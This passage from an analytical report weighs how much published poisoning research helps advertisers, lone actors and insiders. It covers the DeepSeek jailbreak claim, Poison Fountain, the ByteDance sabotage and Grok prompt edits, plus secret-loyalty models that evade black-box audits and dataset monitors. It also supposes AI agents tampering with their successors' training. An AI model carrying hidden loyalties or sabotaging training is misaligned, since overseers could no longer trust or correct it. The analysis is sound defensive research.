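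The low-count result seems at first to make poisoning much more affordable for such a buyer. Li said that sites charge a few tens of yuan to publish an article. Suppose the price is 50 yuan and the developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. A buyer who thought they had to plant 0.1% of the data would need about 6 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, which would cost 300 million yuan. If 250 were enough, they would cost 12,500 yuan. Even if only one article in 20 got into the training data, the buyer would need 5,000 articles, costing 250,000 yuan, far less than the advertising budgets Li described.

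However, the figure of 250 is for backdoors, which need a trigger, and an advertiser wants a change that appears without one. Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference with 0.1% poison, but after fine-tuning it shrank to 2.6 percentage points or less in their two largest models. An advertiser therefore has no finding to support the cheap purchase and may get almost nothing from the expensive one.

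A shift of 2.6 points could still be valuable to a very large company if it applied to millions of answers, but it would be hard to prove. Suppose the old model recommended the brand in 50% of its answers and the new one in 52.6%. A vendor would have to ask each model the question roughly 3,000 times to distinguish this shift from chance. That is affordable, but it would only show that the two models differed. The developer would have changed much else, and nobody could tell whether the planted articles caused the shift without a copy of the new model trained on the same data minus those articles. Clients can check search placement in a minute, so they would be foolish to pay for this instead.

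Clients may pay for it anyway. A client who has read that 250 documents can "skew" a model might believe a vendor who offers to plant 250 articles in the next generation of chatbots, and neither could tell whether it had worked when the new models came out. In this trade, the person who gains most from the low-count result may be a vendor who uses it as a sales pitch and profits even if the poisoning fails.

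Some of the articles will end up in training data in any case. Lian warns that material written for search can stay online, where other sites and later models pick it up, until one made-up claim seems to have many independent sources. The law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) note in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that deleting the original is not always enough, because reposts and cached copies may keep it in circulation. A lasting effect is most likely for an obscure product that nobody else has written about. Wang Dingtao names small and new brands among the trade's keenest customers, and they are often in that position. They already publish large numbers of articles for search, so any effect on a later model costs them nothing extra.

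## Lone actors and small groups: the DeepSeek jailbreak claim and Poison Fountain

The best-known claim that a lone actor has poisoned a commercial model also involves text published for another purpose. A person who goes by Pliny the Liberator collects jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards) in a public GitHub repository. In early 2025, Pliny and a security researcher said that a new model had learned from the collection.

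### The DeepSeek claim

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a short prompt that mentioned Pliny and asked R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025, to free itself. R1 then answered without its usual restrictions. The paper reports that the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and concludes that the repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models must have been in the training data. Marco Figueroa works for 0DIN, which runs a reward scheme for people who report flaws in AI models. In a post on X on 29 January, he had already called the case real-world data poisoning.

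Their evidence is that the prompt worked. DeepSeek does not publish its training data, so they could not look for the repository in it, and they report no comparison with other prompts or models. At one point they wrote, more cautiously, that the models must have been "trained on or partially informed by" the repository. They list Figueroa's own announcement on X as confirmation, and also cite a prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI. In July 2024, Romano guessed that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, and R1 came out about six months later. That was a sensible guess about how often developers release models, but it is not evidence of what R1 learned from.

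Live search is another possible explanation. The prompt asked the model to research Pliny's work, which is an odd request if the model can't search, and the only evidence that search was off is the authors' own statement. The prompt may also have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. If R1's safeguards were weak, a similar prompt that named nobody might have worked just as well. Or R1 may have learned about Pliny from news stories and social media, and responded in the role the prompt suggested. In that case the result depended on training data other than the planted repository.

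Simple tests could have helped distinguish these explanations. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could have run it offline. A tester could also have replaced Pliny's name with an invented one. If the prompt still worked, the repository would probably not be the cause.

The closest controlled experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim. In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor for harmful requests, and it had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. A single repository would also be a far smaller share of R1's data than the 0.1% they used. But R1 is much larger than any model they tested, so the claim could still be true, though nobody has shown that it is.

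Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1." They cite the case as evidence that such attacks are already happening, and add that a government or an insider could do far more damage than one person. Their only source is the post by Figueroa and Pliny, and neither publication mentions an independent check.

The low-count result can't have prompted any of this, because it came out eight months later. According to Figueroa, the idea came up in conversations among enthusiasts in the summer of 2024, and he mentions no research paper. If R1 did learn from the repository, Pliny also needed no help getting into the training data, since developers already collect public code.

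### The Qwen episode

Around the same time, Pliny jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and this time openly attributed the jailbreak to live search. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Pliny's explanation that the prompt used the chatbot's search tool to bring in instructions "seeded into the internet months ago". The chatbot then produced obscene rap lyrics that it should have refused.

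Some observers called this training-data poisoning, although Pliny had not. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection, the placing of instructions in material that a model reads while it works on a task. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the repositories, which is what Figueroa and Pliny say happened with R1. The Qwen episode doesn't disprove their claim, but it shows that Pliny's text could have this kind of effect without any training, so their claim depends mostly on their assurance that search was off.

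Kevin Breen of Immersive Labs, another security company, told The Stack that breaking into Google's or OpenAI's training data would be incredibly difficult, while the outside sources that chatbots consult are much easier to poison. He also said that whenever developers fix a jailbreak, someone finds a way around the fix. If he is right, jailbreakers have little reason to poison training data, because a new prompt can work the same day, while planted text takes months to affect a model, if it ever does.

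### A made-up disease and a rumour about rabies

Small groups have also had their clearest successes through live search. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review.

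By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a real but rare condition, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Google's Gemini explained what caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not name the disease, and these are the more impressive ones, as with the fake wristband.

If the team uploaded the studies in 2024, they were at most four months old when Copilot repeated them, so Copilot probably found them by searching. The hoax fooled people too. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake studies in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. A journal article is more likely than an obscure preprint to persuade readers, and other writers may repeat what it says, so a hoax can reach later training data through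 people who believed it.

Members of an anti-AI Reddit forum that tries to feed AI systems false information had been spreading a story that Vice President Vance had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, describes a search summary in June 2026 that contained the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vance. Dellinger attributes this partly to the forum's campaign and partly to the software making false connections between its sources. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the forum had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after its creation.

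Two documents were enough for the disease, and neither group needed to know how many documents a backdoor takes. But such cases are often described as attacks on training. Schneier titled his piece on the BBC's hot-dog test *Poisoning AI Training Data*, although chatbots repeated the reporter's story in less than a day, too soon for it to have entered their training data. Anyone who mistakes these cases for successful training-data poisoning will think training data is much easier to change than it is.

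### How a paper prompted Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is the best evidence that published research has led someone to attempt poisoning. It is a web service that generates faulty code and false text, and its operators ask website owners to pass this material to AI companies' crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and The Register, a British technology news site, reported on it on 11 January 2026.

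According to Futurism, the people behind Poison Fountain write on its website that they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A participant told The Register that nobody could stop a technology that had already spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons".

Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, traces the idea for Poison Fountain largely to Anthropic's 250-document experiment, published in October. The project's supporters took the experiment as confirmation that modern AI systems are easy to subvert. Poison Fountain was released only about two months after the paper, and nothing comparable links the paper to the Pravda network or to China's GEO vendors.

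The word "confirmation" suggests, though, that the founders already believed this. Other opponents of AI had released tarpits in January 2025, before the paper existed. The paper almost certainly encouraged the founders, but they might have started a similar project without it, perhaps later or with a different justification.

The paper also offers little support for Poison Fountain's aim of making models worse in general, especially at programming. Its experiment tested a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain has no trigger. If anything, the result counts against Poison Fountain, because the paper's poison was designed to leave ordinary output unchanged and the attack worked as intended.

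Other readers immediately noticed the mismatch. In *Poison Fountain*, a thread atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter quoted the paper's description of its backdoor and asked how constantly changing poison could achieve any specific, measurable goal.

Press coverage made this mistake easy. Red Hot Cyber reported the finding as showing that a small number of malicious documents can significantly affect a model's behaviour, and did not mention the trigger. Fortune's (2025) article about the paper quoted an expert who worried about models becoming less helpful to certain groups of people, which would be harder to notice than a model not responding at all. The experiment did not test this, though the fear is reasonable. The Croatian news site 24sata did explain, in *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, that the paper was about a backdoor.

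The near-constant count probably does not apply to attacks meant to lower a model's general quality, because faulty code has to compete with every correct program in the training data. It may not apply to planted beliefs for the same reason.

Developers also already train models on plenty of imperfect code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the outside software that programs called on could be found. The check failed for 10.0% of programs in a public dataset of real code and 3.0% of Poison Fountain's. Checking by hand, they found that two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code was defective, but they did not check real code in the same way, so we don't know how much worse Poison Fountain's code is than what models normally learn from.

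Suppose a developer trains on one trillion tokens of code, and that making 0.1% of them faulty would do noticeable harm, though nobody has shown that it would. The project would have to get a billion faulty tokens into the dataset. That is about 600,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or 2,400 times the 250 documents their paper is known for.

### How much has reached the crawlers

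Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026, all from the project's own web address. They also looked up one independent website that someone had disclosed as serving the material, and Common Crawl had no record of it. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they fetch.

Take-up also looks modest on Reddit, where the project has its own forum. Its developer wrote 53.6% of the posts there and announced 11 new versions between February and June. Claims that the poison worked appeared in 39.5% of the forum's threads, and expressions of doubt appeared in 16.3%. Across all the forums in the study, 45 threads with comments mentioned Poison Fountain, and about 12 of them included a claim that someone had deployed it.

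Filters would not reliably stop the material that does get collected. The code passed a public filtering pipeline almost as often as real code. The text's pass rate ranged from 0.1% in one pipeline to 50.8% in another. But the team did not train a model on this material, so the study offers no evidence that Poison Fountain has made a model worse.

The project also has to advertise to find website owners, and AI developers can read the same announcements. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced three addresses into Common Crawl, all of which had appeared in community posts, and they suggest that developers use such posts as a warning. On Hacker News, several people predicted that AI companies would easily filter the material out, and one thought the companies would be grateful for free practice data.

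Another commenter disagreed: "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve." A filter strict enough to catch every faulty program will also throw away good ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking whether programs behave correctly and whether claims are true, which is likely to cost far more than checking whether a document looks normal. Poison Fountain could therefore make AI development more expensive without changing any model, and people who want to slow the industry might count that as a success. Only 14 of its documents are known, so developers don't yet have much reason to pay for these checks.

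### Why people in the industry would work from outside

According to Red Hot Cyber, The Register reported that five people take part in Poison Fountain and that some of them work for major companies. Futurism says Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. 24sata reports only that The Register's source, who asked for anonymity, claimed to work for one of the large US technology companies involved in the AI boom. If the source was exaggerating, there may be no insider involvement to explain.

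If the claim is true, people with jobs in the industry chose a method open to anyone who can run a website. They may have had no alternative. Most employees of a large company presumably cannot edit training data, and those who can would risk their careers and possibly prosecution by tampering with it. Offering faulty code to website owners who have asked for it is much harder to punish, although 24sata notes that it also raises legal and ethical questions.

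A secret attack would also fit the group's aims poorly. The project's statement is directed at machine intelligence in general, but an employee who tampered with one company's data would damage only that company's models. According to 24sata, The Register's source also wanted to show that AI has an Achilles heel. Faulty data hidden inside one company wouldn't show the public this unless somebody exposed it.

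People who work at AI companies should also be able to tell a backdoor from a general loss of quality. They may have read the paper carelessly, or they may have cited it because Anthropic's name made the project sound credible to website owners. In the second case, they used the paper more to recruit than as a source of ideas, much as a GEO vendor could use it in a sales pitch.

Their choice says little about insiders in general. Somebody who had quietly altered a company's training data would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

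### Encouragement and ability

The encouragement looks real but small so far. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 930,000 Reddit posts and found 3,312 about specific actions against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own forum. The search missed many actions for which no tool was named, so the true share is uncertain, but poisoning language models is clearly a minority interest even among people who oppose AI.

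A ready-made tool seems to attract far more people than a finding. Nightshade, a tool from University of Chicago researchers, alters pictures so that image models trained on them learn the wrong things. The researchers reported that fewer than 100 of these pictures could corrupt a Stable Diffusion model's response to a chosen prompt. After they released Nightshade in January 2024, people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. Nightshade had 465 mentions in the Reddit study, compared with 64 for Poison Fountain.

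Artists can use Nightshade without understanding how it works, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that ready-made code helps less skilled people most. Its downloads are not evidence that it damaged any commercial model, and later research found that such protections weaken once developers adapt. Souly and colleagues released no code, so although their paper gave amateurs a reason to try poisoning, it didn't give them the tools.

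Among people with few pages and little money, the figure of 250 matters most to those who own a small website. One person can produce 250 pages, and a hobbyist can get that many crawled. In six months, Common Crawl stored 495 distinct pages from a single tarpit run by the tarpit's developer. Filters like FineWeb's kept only about 3% of such pages, which would leave about 15. An ordinary blog with a few hundred sensible pages would probably get many more through. Its owner might give up if told that an attack needed 155,000 documents, but try if told it needed 250. A person without a website would still have to rely on other people's, and Graf and colleagues detected comments on only 3.4% of pages.

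Few of the lone actors in these cases would have much use for a backdoor. A jailbreaker can write a new prompt instead, and a hoaxer can reach users through live search. A protester who wants everyone to see AI fail gains nothing from a fault that appears only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

A lone saboteur who wanted AI agents to run a harmful command is the exception, because this person would gain more than encouragement from the research. It shows that the behaviour can last through post-training and roughly how much text it took. Hu and colleagues' attack had some success with 500,000 tokens of poison, which one person could publish, although they mixed it straight into the training data of models far smaller than commercial ones. The saboteur could wait a year for the poison to work and then supply the trigger. No such saboteur has come to public attention, but a working backdoor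 would be hard to notice until someone used it.

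## Insiders at AI developers: sabotage incidents and secret-loyalty experiments

An insider doesn't have to rely on a crawler to collect their text or on a developer to keep it. ByteDance publicly blamed an insider for tampering with its AI systems in 2024, and xAI blamed insiders for tampering with its own twice in 2025. None of the three incidents involved poisoned data.

### The ByteDance intern

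In October 2024, a message spread through groups on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, claiming that an intern had sabotaged the training of a large model at a leading technology company. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. In the translation Futurism quotes, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but that the interference had not affected its products or large models.

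Wu (2024) summarises a fuller account from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. The intern was a doctoral student who, frustrated with how the team allocated its resources, used hostile code to disrupt its training runs. Training became unstable and the results fell short of expectations, and one of ByteDance's machine-learning teams could not work out why.

The size of the damage is disputed. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) gives $10 million, but that figure came from social media posts, and ByteDance called the rumoured losses seriously exaggerated. In November the company sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), legal experts thought this sum matched the direct losses, including wasted computing power. If they were right, those losses were about a ninth of the headline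 figure. The intern has repeatedly denied involvement, and the claims against them are still allegations.

Suing an intern for so much money is unusual in China, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Yicai Global reports that a few days after news of the lawsuit, an image-generation paper with the intern as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper came from ByteDance's commercial technology department and Peking University. Someone with that much skill would hardly need a published paper to learn how to spoil a training run.

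The team noticed the problem because its training was going badly, whereas a successful backdoor would give a team much less warning. Neither Wu nor TechNode explains how ByteDance then traced the problem to the intern.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

The xAI incidents involved the system prompt, the written instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users of X noticed that the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

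Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line to Grok's prompt without asking anyone, that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk, who owns the company, was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could find the line because xAI let them read the prompt.

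The second change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. In the part of its statement that VentureBeat quotes, xAI mentions only an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

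This time the replies were so strange that outsiders could spot the problem without reading the prompt. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about white farmers. She told Newsday that somebody seemed to have hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. If she was right, a more careful insider might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

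Outsiders can't easily tell a rogue employee's change from a company decision. Musk often makes the same claims about South Africa himself, and the only evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) also reports that by April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that further training or some other hidden control may be the cause, but an ordinary model update or different search results could also explain it.

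These incidents show how much an insider can do without poisoning anything. A new line in the prompt takes effect at once, needs no training, and can concern any subject. An insider with access to the finished model can also train a poisoned copy elsewhere and swap it for the real one, an option Banerjee and Aarne take more seriously. The developer can catch the swap by comparing the digital fingerprint of the model in use with that of the approved version.

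The simple methods have drawbacks. Anyone with access to a prompt can read what was changed, and the company can restore the old version in minutes. A disposition learned in training can't be found by reading the prompt, and it stays when the prompt changes. After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub and promised extra checks on changes and round-the-clock monitoring. These measures make poisoning the training data slightly more attractive by comparison, at least to an insider who wants the change to last.

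### Who has inside access

Engineers and junior researchers have the most direct access, because they work on the training software, the data and the weights every day. Banerjee and Aarne note that this work also attracts less attention than an executive's actions. But each engineer or researcher may have access to only part of the process.

Executives have authority rather than daily access. They can often override security controls, present unusual requests as business needs, and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, Enron and Theranos as examples of what can happen when leaders answer to nobody. But an executive who has not trained a model in years would need help from engineers, any of whom could report the plan.

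Data contractors write or rate examples for post-training. They usually can't see the rest of the dataset and may not know what the developer checks for. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine purchased data more closely than their own data. They say suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with the data they sell.

A state can recruit any of these people or steal their passwords. Banerjee and Aarne give a fictional example set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives break into several engineers' accounts, study the developer's data filters, and then publish poisoned code that they know will pass. Because the operatives only read the company's files and do the poisoning from outside, a record of changes to the company's data would not reveal the attack. An hour with the real filters would help them more than publications about filters at other companies.

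AI agents are the newest group with inside access. Developers already use models to write code, and many want them to do AI research as well. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent with goals of its own might tamper with the training of its successor. When they wrote, they thought models probably couldn't do this yet but might soon be able to. Asking what a publication adds makes less sense for AI agents, because an agent trained on the public web may already have learned from the poisoning literature.

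An AI agent could also carry out someone else's plan. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones have written. If an insider gave one model a secret loyalty, that model might pass it on to its successors through this text after the insider had left the company.

### Why post-training data may get less checking

Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning post-training data may succeed more often than poisoning the public web, partly because an insider can study the filters. Developers also probably check post-training data less carefully, since they know that strangers try to poison web pages but may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

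The claim about checking is a judgement, and no published measurement confirms it. But staff could read a larger share of post-training datasets, because these are far smaller than pretraining ones and developers choose much of their content deliberately. Whether staff do so probably varies between companies, and an employee would know this much better than any outside researcher.

Insiders also have an advantage in timing, because if they can add examples near the end of post-training, little training remains to undo the effect.

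### Training a loyalty to one politician

The experiments closest to what a malicious insider might attempt appeared in May 2026. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They wanted each model to favour a particular politician, whom they did not name. If a user held extreme views and was considering violence or sabotage that would benefit this politician, the model was meant to encourage the user. In all other conversations, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

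They call the loyalty narrow because it appears only under these conditions. It is still broader than the backdoors in most poisoning experiments, because the model has to recognise a kind of situation, rather than a fixed phrase, and write a suitable reply.

Models of all three sizes learned the loyalty about equally well. It appeared in about 70% of 200 new conversations where it should have. It also appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1 in 100 where a different politician stood to benefit. Another AI model judged the conversations, and a check by hand suggested that it slightly overcounted loyal behaviour. A model given a cruder version of the training was less precise, and also encouraged extreme acts in about a fifth of the conversations about other politicians, mostly ones with a similar political profile.

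The researchers then tried to find the loyalty by black-box auditing, which means questioning a model without looking at its weights. They used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its reply. They repeated these techniques with auditors whose knowledge ranged from the bare fact that models can have hidden aims to every detail of this model's aim. The auditors found nothing unless they knew which politician the model was loyal to. Even those who knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour failed in every attempt.

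Once the auditors knew the politician's name, 21 of 450 attempts on the three main models succeeded, or about 5%. Direct questioning alone succeeded in 3 to 5 of 30 attempts on each model, and untrained versions of the same models produced no confirmed successes. An auditor can ask many questions, so one who guessed the right politician would have had a fair chance of seeing something odd. Recognising it would have been harder than in the experiment, where the researchers knew exactly which answers counted.

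They also used Petri, an automated agent that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. Its scores hardly distinguished the loyal models from untrained ones until they gave it both the politician and the kind of user. It then brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, because small models sometimes go along with extreme requests.

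### Thinning out the poison

In the main experiment, about 65% of the training examples were poisoned, too much for an insider to hide. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. They kept the number of poisoned examples nearly constant, at about 48,000 counting repeats, and lowered the percentage by adding ordinary conversations.

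They also tested whether a developer would notice the poison. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated 100 random examples from each dataset on a scale of 1 to 5 for how worrying each one was.

| Share of poison | Loyalty appeared when it should | Poisoned examples among those rated 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

The differences in the middle column are small enough to be chance. So the loyalty persisted through a fourfold increase in total data, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. These runs don't show how few examples would have been enough, because the researchers did not reduce the number.

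Auditors had even less success with the diluted models. Those who knew which politician was involved succeeded in only 2 of 450 attempts, and Petri brought out the loyalty in 3 of 300 conversations. Part of the reason may be that the loyalty had become less dependable outside the kind of conversation used in training. That would be a drawback for an attacker, because real users' conversations differ from those in a test set.

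The paper calls dataset monitoring a primary line of defence and argues that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is true if investigators can tell which flag to follow. In each batch of 100, the monitor also gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations. At that rate, scanning 1.5 million examples, roughly the size of the most diluted dataset, would produce about 30,000 false alarms. These rates rest on a handful of examples, and the ordinary conversations came from a collection of real chats, some of them unpleasant, so a cleaner dataset might cause fewer false alarms.

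### Would a loyalty need more data than a backdoor?

Unlike a simple backdoor, a secret loyalty has to work in conversations the attacker didn't anticipate. The model must detect when a situation matters to its principal (the person it serves), find an action that helps, and not act on the loyalty in similar situations that don't matter. This suggests that a loyalty takes more training examples than a simple backdoor.

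There is, however, a good argument that training a secret loyalty into a large model could take few examples. The model has already learned from earlier training data who the famous politicians are, what they want and who their enemies are. That data also includes many accounts of salespeople, lobbyists and double agents who hid their real aims. Further training might only have to connect these pieces. Experiments are needed to find out how many examples that takes.

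Lamerton and Roger made one direct comparison between the loyalty and a simple backdoor. They used the same method to train the 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase with a declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty reached 70% only after training on the full file of about 60,000 conversations, about 67 times as many.

That ratio probably exaggerates the difference for someone who wants to stay hidden. After about 1,000 examples, the backdoored model also declared its love in 21% of the conversations without the trigger, which testers could hardly miss. The rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples, so a backdoor that was both reliable and discreet took about a quarter as many examples as the loyalty. Like the early backdoor's declarations, Grok's replies about South Africa appeared where they were not supposed to.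 An insider cares how many examples it takes to keep a behaviour from appearing elsewhere, as well as how many it takes to produce it.

A loyalty that guides a model in everything it does might need still more data. Nobody has publicly built one. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that pretraining poison could produce it, because poisoned web pages may not give an attacker enough control over what the model learns. In that case, mainly insiders would be able to create a broad loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne also think the main obstacle is that current models aren't capable enough. Poisoned data that only gives today's models a simple bias might lead a more capable model to follow a plan. Published methods could therefore become more useful to insiders even if nothing new is published.

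*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the major machine-learning conference ICML 2026, urges researchers to work on the problem now. It argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with loyalties a company admits to, but that hidden ones need technical defences. It cites loyalties that researchers have already trained into open models, and a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The second example is weaker evidence of a plot, since a model can pick up such a habit without anyone planning it.

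The paper's main reason for optimism is that a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. A trigger can be any string of characters, but only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly have arranged for a model to serve them, so auditors can test for loyalty to each one. The results with known politicians support this, but the number of tests grows quickly. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated conversations for each combination of beneficiary and situation, so 100 possible beneficiaries and 50 situations would require 100,000 conversations for every model.

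### Which publications help an insider

An insider who works close to the data gains little from papers about access. Papers about persistence, concealment and the range of behaviour that training can produce are more useful, because they deal with problems an insider still has.

Whether a backdoor survives later training matters most to insiders who work on the early stages. Someone who prepares pretraining data, or a contractor who supplies the first round of examples, can't control what happens to the model afterwards. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues which found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training meant to expose and correct them can hide them instead. Banerjee and Aarne consider the study's technique simple enough for an insider to copy. Hu and colleagues built a backdoor that made agents run harmful commands even after full post-training,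 which would further reassure an early-stage insider. An engineer who adds examples in the final stage needs these findings less.

The literature has become more helpful to attackers who want to conceal poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne cite recent work in which poisoned post-training data got past filters even though the filters were given full information about the attack. The loyalty paper also lists audits that failed. But it reports that the same audits work better once somebody suspects the right principal, and that a cheap monitor flagged some of the poison. Developers can use these findings at least as easily as an insider can.

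The loyalty experiment adds most in breadth. Before it, an insider who wanted a model to favour a person in varied conversations had no public demonstration that the effect could be so selective. The result might encourage an executive with an ambitious plan and no recent technical experience. It might also reduce the number of helpers the executive needs, and so the risk that one of them reveals the plan.

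How much of this counts as uplift depends on what the insider could have learned alone. An engineer at an AI developer can usually run private experiments, and open models of the sizes in these studies are available to anyone. But running experiments on the employer's machines leaves records, and renting machines elsewhere takes time and money. A published result lets a careful insider skip some of those experiments. This saves little for a state with its own laboratory, but more for a contractor or junior employee who understands a paper and has nowhere safe to repeat its experiments.

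This evidence does not show that insiders need new research before they act. The ByteDance intern, if the company's account is right, had a grudge and enough skill. The changes to Grok required only permission to edit a text file, or a way to edit it without permission. The industry employees who reportedly run Poison Fountain had read the 250-document paper and still chose to work from outside.

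### Does a low count help an insider?

An insider who can edit a dataset could always add many poisoned samples. Learning that a few are enough helps such a person mainly because colleagues then have fewer to find.

The German switch that Souly and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no more than 90 examples in a dataset of 100,000. An insider who had seen 90 examples work in a dataset of 1,000, and thought the share mattered, would have planted 9,000 in the larger one. A colleague who read 100 random examples from that dataset would almost certainly come across at least one of the 9,000, but would have only about a 9% chance of coming across one if 90 were planted.

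Scanning the whole dataset automatically helps less than one might expect. In the loyalty experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the monitor, gave its top rating to about 40% of the poisoned examples and about 2% of the ordinary ones.

| Poisoned examples in 100,000 | Poisoned examples flagged | Ordinary examples flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | 3,600 | about 1,800 | about 66% |
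| 90 | 36 | about 2,000 | about 2% |

In the first case, a reviewer who opens a few flagged examples will see a pattern. In the second, the reviewer has to go through about 55 ordinary examples for each poisoned one, and may decide that the monitor is broken. The calculation also assumes that the poison looks worrying. A reply in German doesn't, so a monitor for dangerous content might flag none of the 90.

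The low-count result helps an insider who already has plenty of access by showing how few examples are enough. But an insider who planted 90 examples of loyalty to a politician would probably take the risk and gain nothing. The loyalty experiment used 60,000 conversations, which would make up most of a dataset of 100,000. Until somebody shows that a loyalty takes far fewer examples, an insider who wants to train one into a model has to hide a great deal of text about the person the model would serve.

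Data contractors gain in a second way, because they often can't contribute much data. One person paid to write examples might contribute a few hundred to a dataset of 100,000. That person would need dozens of accomplices for an attack that required 9% of the data, but might need none if 90 examples were enough. The contractor still has to get the examples past the developer's review, and can't choose the learning rate or the order of the data, both of which changed the outcome in the same experiments.

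### Logs, reviewers and the law

A small edit leaves less poison to find, but if the developer logs every change to its data, the log shows who added 90 examples just as it would show who added 9,000. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such logs in storage that nobody can rewrite and requiring more than one person to approve each change. They also suggest planting known bad examples from time to time to check whether the filters still catch them.

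These measures take time, and Banerjee and Aarne say the inconvenience keeps companies from adopting them. Dividing the filters among several teams, so that no employee understands all of them, may make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who know the whole system. People can also get around rules, as xAI says somebody did with its existing review process in May 2025.

A log is most useful once somebody suspects sabotage. Crude sabotage raises suspicion, as at ByteDance, where training runs were visibly failing. A good backdoor might give nobody a reason to check the log for years. The insider may have left by then, but their name would still be in the log, and the prospect of being identified may deter people more than any filter.

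It is unclear whether US criminal law covers all sabotage by insiders. Banerjee and Aarne write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether it covers employees who corrupt a model through access they were entitled to use. A company can still dismiss and sue the employee, as ByteDance did with its intern, whom it also reported to the university.

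People who plan to stay in the industry have good reason to fear this. A hacker working for a foreign government has much less to fear, because the log will show the name of the engineer whose password the hacker stole. An executive may also have less to fear, if they can decide who reads the log.

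## The four kinds of poisoner compared

Each kind of poisoner faces a different obstacle, so a finding that helps one may be useless to another. The table groups findings by topic, where "count" is how many poisoned documents are enough, "access" is how to get text into a dataset, "persistence" is what survives later training, and "retrieval" is how to plant pages for live search.

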